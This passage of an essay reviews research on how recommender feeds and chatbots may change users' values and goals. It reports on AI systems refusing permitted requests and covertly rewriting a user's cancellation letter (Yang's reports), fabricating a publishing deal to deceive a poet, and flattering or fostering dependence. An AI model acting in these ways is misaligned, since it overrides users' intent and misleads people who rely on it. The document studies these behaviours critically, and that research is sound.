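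Many people will think the trainer does Diana a favour, but few will say the same about the system that converts Bob. If both judgements are right, no general rule based only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores can handle both cases correctly, because it must give the same recommendation in each.

Perhaps the trainer should not nudge Diana, since she has said no and Carroll and colleagues themselves worry that overruling her would be paternalistic. But the same problem would still arise for Mara, whose scores for an evening of filming could be identical whether her friend or the device gave her the ambition. Like a test of an end's content, the scores leave out how her wants changed.

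The model could record this, since it can include as much of a person's history as we like, and that would distinguish the friend from the device. But a designer would then have to decide which parts of the history count against an influence, and philosophers have disputed that for decades. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their model lets people score what happens to them but gives them no direct way to score a change from one set of wants to another. They suggest that adding one might help to capture autonomy.

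Nora Ammann's core claim in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are troubling, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. The abstract of Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* similarly contrasts malleable values with the assumption that they are fixed.

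The scoring rules can produce both kinds of failure. Scoring by present wants can reward illegitimate change, as when the system converts Bob, and scoring by initial wants can block legitimate change, as when the chatbot keeps Charlie from questioning his habits. Ammann uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power by proper procedures, and proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it herself. Ammann's account is therefore historical, like the tests of Dworkin, Christman and Mele, and can likewise distinguish the friend's influence from the device's.

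Self-determination is harder to apply when a person has set limits on her own future. Suppose Mara, while devoted to nursing, tells an assistant to talk her out of quitting whenever she raises the idea. Ten years later she has good reasons to quit, but the assistant keeps talking her out of it. She chose the restriction herself, and it now prevents her from deciding again.

In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran try to express limits on influence mathematically. They describe several meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences should develop. One, called bounded influence, limits how much and how fast a system may shift what a person wants. They measure the shift by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The total divergence must stay within a budget, *B*, and no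 single step may exceed a maximum, δ<sub>max</sub>.

The overall budget would catch the device that changes Mara slightly every night for three years, while a limit on single steps would miss it. But the designer still has to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of life. A budget also measures only the size of a change, not how it came about. An assistant that argued Mara into a new ambition within weeks, as her friend did, might exceed the budget, while one that flattered her into a slightly smaller change could stay within it.

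## What experiments on recommender feeds have measured

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation showed that a program can learn to change its users if doing so increases its reward. Testing whether deployed feeds do this requires experiments on real users, and researchers have now run several large trials. In these trials they mostly measured clicks, time spent, mood and political attitudes, and they never asked participants what they wanted to do with their lives. A feed could keep Mara watching for an extra ten minutes a day, leave her irritable and persuade her that hospitals are badly run without changing her wish to be a nurse.

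### Turning the ranking off

The best-known experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics worked with researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Meta could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment, which followed about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. Some kept the usual ranking, and others got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first.

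The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less abuse. Their political knowledge, opinions on issues and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) didn't change significantly. In a second experiment, the team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and participants knew less about the news but were no less polarized. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much content people saw from sources that shared their politics, and this had no effect on polarization either.

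These null results are strong evidence against the idea that Facebook's ranking was keeping partisans hostile from month to month, and that they would soon calm down without it. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. Among a hundred people ordered from least to most polarized, a change of that size would move someone in the middle past roughly one other person. The results are much weaker evidence about how people came to hold their attitudes, because many participants had been using ranked feeds for years, and any effects of that use could persist after the ranking was removed.

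### Turning the ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, when X (formerly Twitter) let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment turned ranking on for some participants and off for others.

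As on Facebook, turning the ranked feed off did not change people's political attitudes, but turning it on moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, those who switched to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties, affective polarization and well-being did not change.

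The difference between the two directions may be due to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed users more posts from political activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative ones. Because a chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows, someone who turned the ranking off again would keep part of its effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched would now contain a share of posts from conservative accounts about 60 per cent higher than the feeds of those who had never switched. This could help explain the Facebook results, although X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner. The difference may also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from those who hadn't. It remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education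 and similar characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

One of the outcomes comes close to measuring people's ends. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, and those who switched to the ranked feed gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime, immigration and inflation. They may have come to care about different things. But someone who sees a lot of posts about crime may also conclude that crime is rising and move it up her list, even though she values safety no more than before. The survey can't distinguish this kind of change from a change in ends.

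The new follows matter because they are a habit that outlasts the influence that produced it. If a ranked feed leads Mara to follow forty former nurses, she will still see posts from all forty after she turns the ranking off. She chose to follow each of them, so she may regard the resulting feed as entirely her own doing.

### Reordering the posts

Other researchers have written their own rankings to test whether changing a feed changes its effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day trial in which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts down people's feeds on X. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

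Stray and colleagues then ran a much longer trial on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five rankings against the platforms' own. One ranked posts that showed compassion or curiosity higher and insults and outrage lower, while another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and reduced an overall index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Time on each platform changed by less than half a minute a day, and it increased on X.

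An effect of 0.027 doesn't contradict the 2020 experiments, because it is about the smallest they could have detected. A platform may be able to produce a larger effect, since the browser extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, journalists and politicians might also write different posts. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so the gentler feeds weren't simply giving people more of what they liked.

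The trial gives good evidence that the selection of posts can change how people feel about their political opponents, at least a little. But a person can feel warmer towards the other party and still want the same things from politics and from life.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Researchers have also audited feeds by comparing what the ranking selects with what users say they want. These comparisons help show whether users endorse what they see, because a company can't cite clicks as proof of approval if the same users say they would rather not see it.

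*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared tweets from the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets to the ranked feed's by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed's political tweets also expressed much more anger and made readers feel worse about the other party.

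On this evidence, engagement ranking served people's stated wishes badly in politics and about as well as a chronological feed in everything else. Ranking by stated wishes also had problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets by what the user had asked for, the feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile. But they were less partisan mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side, and they were less hostile mostly because they contained fewer attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A quick survey answer also doesn't show that someone wholeheartedly approves of a desire, in Frankfurt's sense. For example, someone may ask for more tweets mocking her opponents but wish, when she thinks about it, that she enjoyed them less.

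A more recent audit asked people about their values instead of about particular posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, using a standard list of 19 values that includes caring, tradition and concern for nature. They used a language model to classify the values expressed by the posts in each person's feed. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted from among those same posts. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, for whom the second correlation was −0.23. For Republicans it was close to zero, and slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

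Replies may be part of the reason. People tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Mara answers every post that calls nurses lazy, the system will probably show her more of them. Epstein and colleagues regard this explanation as unproven, and their data on how individuals engaged with posts came from only 149 people.

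A mismatch between a feed and someone's values isn't always a failure. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) cautions that its method, which orders posts by the values a user reports in a survey, may not show people what they want to see. For example, someone who cares deeply about nature may open X to read about football.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people with stated values. Many of their reflections suggested that platforms rank by engagement because it is good for business, not because it captures what users value.

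These audits can show that a feed serves people badly by their own standards, but not that it has changed those standards, because a successful change would close the gap between the feed and what its users value. An audit might have found that clips about quitting matched Mara's values poorly when she was still devoted to nursing, but three years later the same clips would match them very well. A wide gap is therefore mild evidence that a feed has not changed its users' values, while a narrow one might mean either that it has served them well or that it has changed their values.

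### Using an app more than one wants to

Many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that recommender systems help cause this by undermining users' higher-order goals. These are goals, such as staying healthy or building a career, that people choose on reflection, re-examine from time to time and pursue by coordinating their actions over long periods. They are close to what we have been calling ends.

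Crook calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as though it were maximising a measure that depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. A feed that is rewarded for viewing time is adversarial to Mara whenever she stays up watching before an early shift. Crook adds that people are usually careful around agents whose aims conflict with their own, but don't think to be careful around a feed because it has no body and acts only when someone opens it. Crook admits that researchers have barely tested this last claim.

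Most of the evidence he cites on compulsive use is correlational. For example, people who rely more on recommendations also watch more video than they should, but people who watch a lot of video will also come across more recommendations. Marotta and Acquisti's experiment, described in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, gives stronger evidence about self-control. They blocked social media sites for a group of online workers during working hours, and the workers completed more tasks and earned more. This suggests that the sites had been getting in the way of something the workers wanted, though it doesn't show whether the ranking or just the presence of friends and news was responsible.

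Experiments in which people give up a platform entirely have the same limitation. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 trial, and *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports those two effects from a later trial. Feeling better after leaving Facebook is a change of mood, and it could come from losing the ranking, the arguments or the holiday photographs.

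Compulsive use is nearly the opposite of a change in ends. Like Frankfurt's first addict, a person who complains that she can't stop scrolling still has the goal that scrolling interferes with, but she has lost some of her ability to act on it. In Prunkl's terms, this is a loss of agency. If the feed had changed her ends as well, she might scroll for just as long without complaining, and would then appear in surveys of regret as a satisfied user. Graff suggests that people may come to doubt a commitment after enough diversion. Compulsive use could lead to a change in ends this way, but none of these studies followed people for long enough to see whether it does.

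### Asking people whether their choices feel like their own

*Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is unusual in measuring how autonomous people felt. Half of the 200 Chinese undergraduates in the study avoided personalised feeds for 14 days but kept using the same platforms through subscriptions, searches and chronological feeds. The students rated several statements, including one about whether their choices of content expressed who they really were.

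The average score of students who gave up personalised feeds fell from 3.65 to 3.28 on a five-point scale in the first week, then rose to 3.92 by the end of the second. A week after they returned to their usual feeds, it was 3.72. The other students' scores hardly changed. The early drop probably reflects the effort of having to find things without personalised feeds. Giving up those feeds did not significantly change how extreme the students' political views were or how clear their ideas about themselves were, and Zhu and Wang say two weeks is too short to establish lasting changes in taste or identity.

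There are also reasons to be cautious about the rise. The students knew which group they were in and could earn a bonus for sticking to the rules. Zhu and Wang also left out 32 people who withdrew or didn't comply, and who may well have liked the experience least. The scores also measure whether people feel autonomous, not whether they are, so Mara would give very high scores on the morning after somebody fitted the device.

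In a second experiment, 286 students had five seconds to choose between two equivalent products. Labelling one of them "Recommended for You" raised the proportion who picked it from 48 to 65 per cent. When students read two arguments about a political issue and wrote down their own view, a similar label moved them only about four points out of a hundred towards the recommended side. People seem to follow recommendations most readily when they are in a hurry and don't much mind what they get. This is some reason to doubt that a recommendation can easily give anyone a new end. But Mara's ambition could have grown out of thousands of quick choices about what to watch next, none of which would have seemed worth thinking about.

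### Why ends are hard to measure

To find out whether a feed changed Mara's ends, we would need to know what she would have come to want without it, and there is no record of that. Researchers normally compare groups instead. Comparing nurses who watch such clips with nurses who don't would be misleading, because people who already dream of an audience are more likely to watch. Random assignment solves that problem, but Mara's colleagues can still watch the clips and talk about them at lunch. If the feed affects her through them, she may change almost as much without the feed as with it, and the comparison will understate the effect.

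Trials can also easily miss rare changes. If 5 per cent of nurses would develop an ambition like Mara's anyway, and the platform gives it to one more nurse in 500, then in a trial with 2,500 nurses in each group, about 125 would develop the ambition without the feed and about 130 with it. Chance would often produce a bigger difference. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need roughly 380,000 nurses, split evenly between the two groups, but the country has only 300,000.

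Another difficulty is that trials lasting a few months may miss slow change, as people who worry about feeds often point out in reply to null results. If a feed shifted some attitude by 0.03 standard deviations every three months, the total would reach 0.6 after five years, which would be a large change. If the shift levelled off after the first three months, it would stay at 0.03. Stray and colleagues suspect that their six-month trial measured the settled effect, since users tend to adapt to a new ranking within about three months. But that figure is based on how people use platforms, and nobody knows how long they take to settle into a new ambition.

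But a trial that is too short to rule out slow change can't support it either, and answering every null result by asking for a longer trial makes the claim untestable. For the claim to be taken seriously, its proponents need to say how large a change they expect and over what period.

The experiments so far suggest that feeds can change people's opinions about current events and their feelings about opponents, by small amounts and within weeks or months. They are evidence against the claim that turning a ranking on or off quickly changes party loyalty or greatly changes how much partisans hate each other. They have not tested whether years of using a feed can give someone a vocation, a faith or a wish to be famous. The political results are a poor guide to this, because adults may hold on to a party more firmly than to a half-formed idea about what to do next.

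A better test would start with people new to a platform, randomly assign them different feeds and follow them for years. Researchers could ask them at intervals what they would give up for what, which is harder to answer without thinking than a question about values. They could also tell some participants how the feed had chosen its posts, and see whether those people still wanted what they had come to want. The platforms are best placed to run this trial, since they control the feeds and already keep the records. The result would still be an average, so it might show that the feed had made 600 of the country's nurses want to become video makers, but not whether Mara was one of them.

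## How conversational AI shapes users' goals

A feed can only show Mara what other people have posted. If she tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she is thinking of leaving nursing, it answers her, and it will answer again the next night. Her friend also changed her ends by talking to her, so a conversation isn't wrong just because it leaves someone wanting something new. But it is hard to tell conversations like the friend's from ones that work more like the device. Some chatbot trials come closer to this question than the feed trials did, because participants reported their values or what they wanted in future. But many lasted a single session, and few lasted more than a month.

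### Which considerations get attention

Someone deciding whether to take a job can't think about everything at once, so a chatbot may affect her decision just by dwelling on some considerations more than others. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether this happens when the chatbot takes no side. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from online posts. In one, the poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that the poster and a partner both preferred. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster. They then read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how much each resembled them, from 1 to 6.

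Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and never to recommend anything, and the instructions didn't name any values.

Rahman and colleagues used the ratings to calculate how much weight people gave to personal values, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. People who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than people who read the summary. All three chatbots had this effect. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for success and power, and people's concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, which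 nobody discussed with a chatbot, the differences between the groups had almost disappeared.

The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may have come from extra time spent thinking. Participants were also advising strangers, and Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action the participants recommended. So we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's advice.

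The questionnaire comes much closer than clicks do to measuring people's ends, because it treats values as goals that apply across many situations. But a person who gives a value more weight for fifteen minutes has not acquired a new end. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting priorities, which usually change over years, from the values active while she makes a particular judgement. They compare the chatbot's effect to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass.

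A brief shift in someone's values can still matter if they act while it lasts. If Mara sends her resignation while talking to the chatbot, the extra weight she gives success may be gone by the next morning, but she will still have lost her job. A year of making videos could then give her an end that the conversation did not. She also couldn't protect herself by avoiding chatbots she distrusted, because participants' ratings of their chatbot didn't predict how much their values changed.

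Chatbots instructed to persuade can have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that five-minute chats with such a chatbot changed people's moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. People found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people's moral judgements can change without their values changing, despite the paper's title. Someone may judge a lie more harshly because she has noticed that it hurts people she already cared about.

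Existing values can also limit persuasion. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment in which 336 people discussed American defence spending with chatbots that used the same accurate facts but framed them in pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. Arguments that matched people's values persuaded them, while mismatched arguments tended to push them the other way. This is evidence about opinions, and people's values seem to have affected how they responded to the arguments without changing. But a chatbot that knew Mara wanted recognition could present an audience as a way to get it, and she might come to want the audience for its own sake.

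### From a vague hope to a goal

Mara's ambition might begin as a feeling that she explains things well and nobody notices. Friends, teachers and careers advisers have always helped people turn such feelings into goals. Fourati and colleagues note that even which options are proposed can matter. They cite the compromise effect, in which adding an option makes the one in the middle more attractive. If a chatbot suggests that Mara could stay on the ward, go part-time and film at weekends, or resign on Monday, going part-time may appeal to her partly because resigning is on the list.

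Trials of chatbot coaches suggest that they improve people's goals more easily than they strengthen people's commitment to those goals. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports that guidance and feedback from a chatbot led people to set better goals and make better plans, but didn't make them more committed to the goals or more inclined to act on them.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 people to discuss their career goals with a chatbot called Leon, to answer written questions on much the same topics, or to get no support. Two weeks later, the people who talked to Leon had made about a third of a standard deviation more progress than those without support. They hadn't made significantly more progress than the people who answered the written questions,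 though they felt more accountable to someone. Much of the benefit may have come from taking the time to think about their goals.

People may also resist goals that an AI writes for them. In the experiment behind *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), participants wrote at least 100 words about their past year. Some then wrote three goals for themselves, while others retyped, word for word, three goals that a language model had based on their reflections. The paper concludes that the model's goals motivated participants less because the model had written them.

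This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a ready-made goal doesn't easily take hold even when it draws on the person's own account of her life. But these participants had copied out their goals and could hardly have mistaken them for their own work. If Mara spent forty conversations suggesting things, having the chatbot rephrase them and adopting the new wording, nobody could easily say whose idea the audience was. Some borrowing of this sort happens within ten minutes. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' advice resembled what their own chatbot had written more than it resembled what the same model had written to someone else about the same dilemma.

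The goal is still just as much Mara's even though she didn't form it alone. She and her friend probably couldn't say who first mentioned videos either. It matters more whether she judged each suggestion as it came and would have objected if one had sounded wrong. The coaching trials measured progress and commitment, which would look the same whether someone had judged the suggestions or just gone along with them.

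### Agreeing with a passing wish

Language models tend to agree with their users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers call this sycophancy, and training on users' ratings can encourage it. Nurses who say after a bad shift that they are going to quit often return to work within days, perhaps because the person they told replied, "You always say that," which a chatbot is less likely to say.

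*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) concludes that when a system selects information to suit a user's hypothesis, the user becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth. If wishes strengthened in the same way, a chatbot could turn a wish Mara had on a bad evening into a settled plan by giving her a few more reasons for it each time she mentioned it.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that sycophantic chatbots reinforce people's existing leanings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money or how much of it to give away. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's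 leaning. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot and made allowances for its flattery. When the researchers instructed it to be even more sycophantic, people's choices converged less but were still no further apart than without a chatbot. People who used AI at least weekly were, if anything, harder to mislead. The pattern was similar for choices with correct answers and choices that depended on people's preferences, so the result isn't only about facts.

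The experiment is good evidence that one sycophantic conversation needn't make people more extreme. It is weaker evidence about a wish that someone raises after every late shift for a year. Each participant had just formed a leaning on a new problem, and didn't return to it. In the first week, Mara might learn everything useful about making videos that she can get from the chatbot. Later conversations would contain little new information but just as much praise.

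People may also want more agreement about their own lives than about investments. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss personal matters with three chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed. Those who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

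*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) retells the story of a man in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot discussed the poems with him at length and praised them. After some months, it claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract for him, with a 100,000-yuan advance and 30 per cent of the royalties. It named a real place in his town where an agent would meet him to sign. He prepared carefully for the appointment, but nobody came. When he realised that the chatbot had invented the deal, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversations and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

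The chatbot plainly gave him false beliefs, but its effect on his ends is less clear. He was apparently already writing poems for their own sake. He may always have hoped to publish them, in which case the chatbot deceived him about how close he was. Or publication may have been an idle thought that months of praise turned into something he organised his life around. If he had stopped caring about publication once he learned the truth, that would suggest the wish had depended on the false promises. If he still cared, the wish might be his own, or the praise might have instilled it strongly enough that it lasted after he learned the promises were false.

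Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between opting for a new life, converting to it and drifting into it. A person who opts faces a large and perhaps irreversible choice and accepts it as her own, whereas someone who drifts reaches a new life through habit and circumstance. Ji worries that AI can make drifting look like opting. After a hundred conversations about filming, Mara might see resigning as just the next step, though she would later remember it as choosing her future.

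### Company and approval

People care more about someone's opinion of their plans if they enjoy that person's company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI system behaves like someone who wants a relationship. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

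At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their scores at the start. In a separate group who talked to the AI only once, there was no significant difference a month later. The warm versions had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

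Unlike nearly all the other trials, this one measured a change in what people wanted. But they may have wanted the chatbot's company as a means of feeling less lonely, rather than as an end. And 23 per cent of the participants wanted it more while enjoying it less, which sounds like the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. They didn't ask participants whether they were glad to have the new desire.

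Kirk and others argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that a person's goals form partly within her relationships with AI. If the relationship matters to her, it shapes what she wants and how she perceives what she gets.

By this argument, conversational AI might be especially good at changing what people want, because users may care about pleasing it. If the chatbot seems delighted whenever Mara films something, she may film more and eventually adopt the goal she has been acting out, as people do in groups that expect enthusiasm. This is plausible, but none of these trials tested whether people adopt the goals a companion praises.

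There is also nothing suspect about preferences that two parties form together. Couples discover that they want children or a house by the sea, even though neither partner had a fixed view before they met. Partners also disagree, bring in things they learned elsewhere, and hear objections from relatives. An AI companion that always agrees doesn't offer this disagreement, and it may make a person less interested in hearing from anyone else.

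Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of this in a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. People usually preferred to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with a sycophantic chatbot than among those with a neutral one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent just as much time with them. If Mara still has lunch with her sister but discusses her future only with the chatbot, she no longer hears her sister's objections to her plans.

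Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and a follow-up survey about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship with lower well-being, through reduced contact with other people. But only 439 of the original users answered the second survey. Users also chose for themselves whether to use companions, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to the characters for comfort. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews shorter studies in which companions relieved loneliness, although in one of them texting a randomly chosen human peer helped more.

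### Asking a chatbot what is right

Some users ask a chatbot whether they are good people or whether a partner deserves them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such conversations among 1.5 million that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers, though not all, work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read and classify the conversations.

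According to Sharma and colleagues, an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentic or her actions less in keeping with her values. In their example, a person knows that a forest is ecologically important, but a conversation pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override its protection. Her beliefs about the forest are still accurate, but her judgement about protecting it no longer reflects what matters to her.

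A transcript seldom reveals a user's actual values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they looked for users who delegated moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI. A user who regularly asks it questions such as whether she is a good person counts as a moderate case. In severe cases, users systematically hand over their moral judgement and may say that they trust only the AI's guidance. Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases at roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, which would be about 48,000 a day at the researchers' illustrative volume of a hundred million daily conversations.

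None of that week's conversations contained clear signs that a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. But the method could detect this only if the user expressed regret, or something similar, before the conversation ended, so it would have missed users whose values changed without their noticing.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' value judgements got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs that distortion had actually occurred got a much lower share than average, probably because those signs often included regret. A good rating therefore shows that the user was content when she gave it, and a company that relied on ratings would get its feedback mainly from users who had no regrets yet.

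These figures measure opportunities for influence, and asking for a verdict is often harmless. People ask priests, relatives and newspaper columnists whether they behaved badly, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't bad in itself. The users usually sought the verdicts themselves, though they rarely disputed them.

Habitual delegation could nonetheless change a person's ends in the way that Nguyen calls application capture. Suppose Mara asks the chatbot whether it is all right to miss her sister's wedding for a filming opportunity, then whether she owes her old colleagues a visit, then whether she is a bad aunt. She still says that family comes first, but after a year of letting the chatbot decide what this requires, she may think that sending a nice message is enough. No single answer gave her a new value, and she might have agreed with each one if she had thought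 it through. She would have trouble noticing the change because she has stopped using her own judgement about what putting family first requires.

### Help with finding and keeping to an end

Chatbots can also strengthen people's control over their own ends. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) compare the immediate benefits of AI with its possible long-term costs. The costs include losing trust in one's own judgement and unconsciously taking on the AI's traits or beliefs, but the benefits include greater confidence in one's abilities and somewhere to explore one's identity without being judged. For example, a teenager who can't tell his parents that he doubts their religion may get his first chance to question an end he inherited by talking to a chatbot, whether or not he keeps it.

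People also struggle to stick to their ends. Alice, whose feed kept diverting her from learning French, could ask an assistant to remind her of it on her free evenings. The feeling of accountability that Leon produced might be just what she needs. But she may also change her mind about French, and an assistant that remembers her old plans may keep reminding her of them.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of assistants that used earlier exchanges against their users. One user asked for a last attempt at an image. The assistant listed the pictures he had requested that day, noted that he had already announced several "final" attempts, and refused to help him procrastinate any further. Although he may well have been procrastinating, he had not asked the assistant to stop him.

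In Yang's experiment with 360 people, some participants told an assistant to write a letter cancelling an arrangement, but it wrote one suspending the arrangement instead. Three-quarters of them sent the letter, including eleven who still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed their instructions. Open resistance is more annoying, but people at least know there is something to argue about. Mara could reasonably authorise an assistant to question her whenever she talked of leaving nursing, provided she could also tell it to stop.

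### Friends, therapists and chatbots

Friends and therapists influence people's goals in most of the ways a chatbot does. The obvious differences are that a chatbot talks to vast numbers of people, can tailor its replies to each of them, belongs to a company that profits from its use, and has no life of its own that Mara's decision could make better or worse. Not all of these differences bear on whether her ends are her own.

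A friend with odd ideas about ambition affects a few people, but ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. A slight tilt towards success, like the one Rahman and colleagues found in three chatbots, could therefore affect a whole profession, as a feed could. Mara's ambition would be no less hers if thousands of other nurses had heard similar things, but scale would affect her autonomy if it deprived her of independent opinions. If her friend, her sister and her manager all asked the same model before advising her, she might take their agreement as confirmation. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's advice was becoming more alike, though they looked at only one conversation per person.

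Personalisation has mattered less than expected in the trials so far. Kirk and colleagues gave some of their participants a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations, and the memory had almost no effect on most of their measures. Ibrahim and colleagues found effects even though their chatbot kept no memory between sessions. Knowing someone well also isn't a threat to autonomy in itself, since therapists need to remember their clients to help them. An adviser who knows Mara well can use that knowledge to point out a consideration she has overlooked or to flatter her in a way she can't resist.

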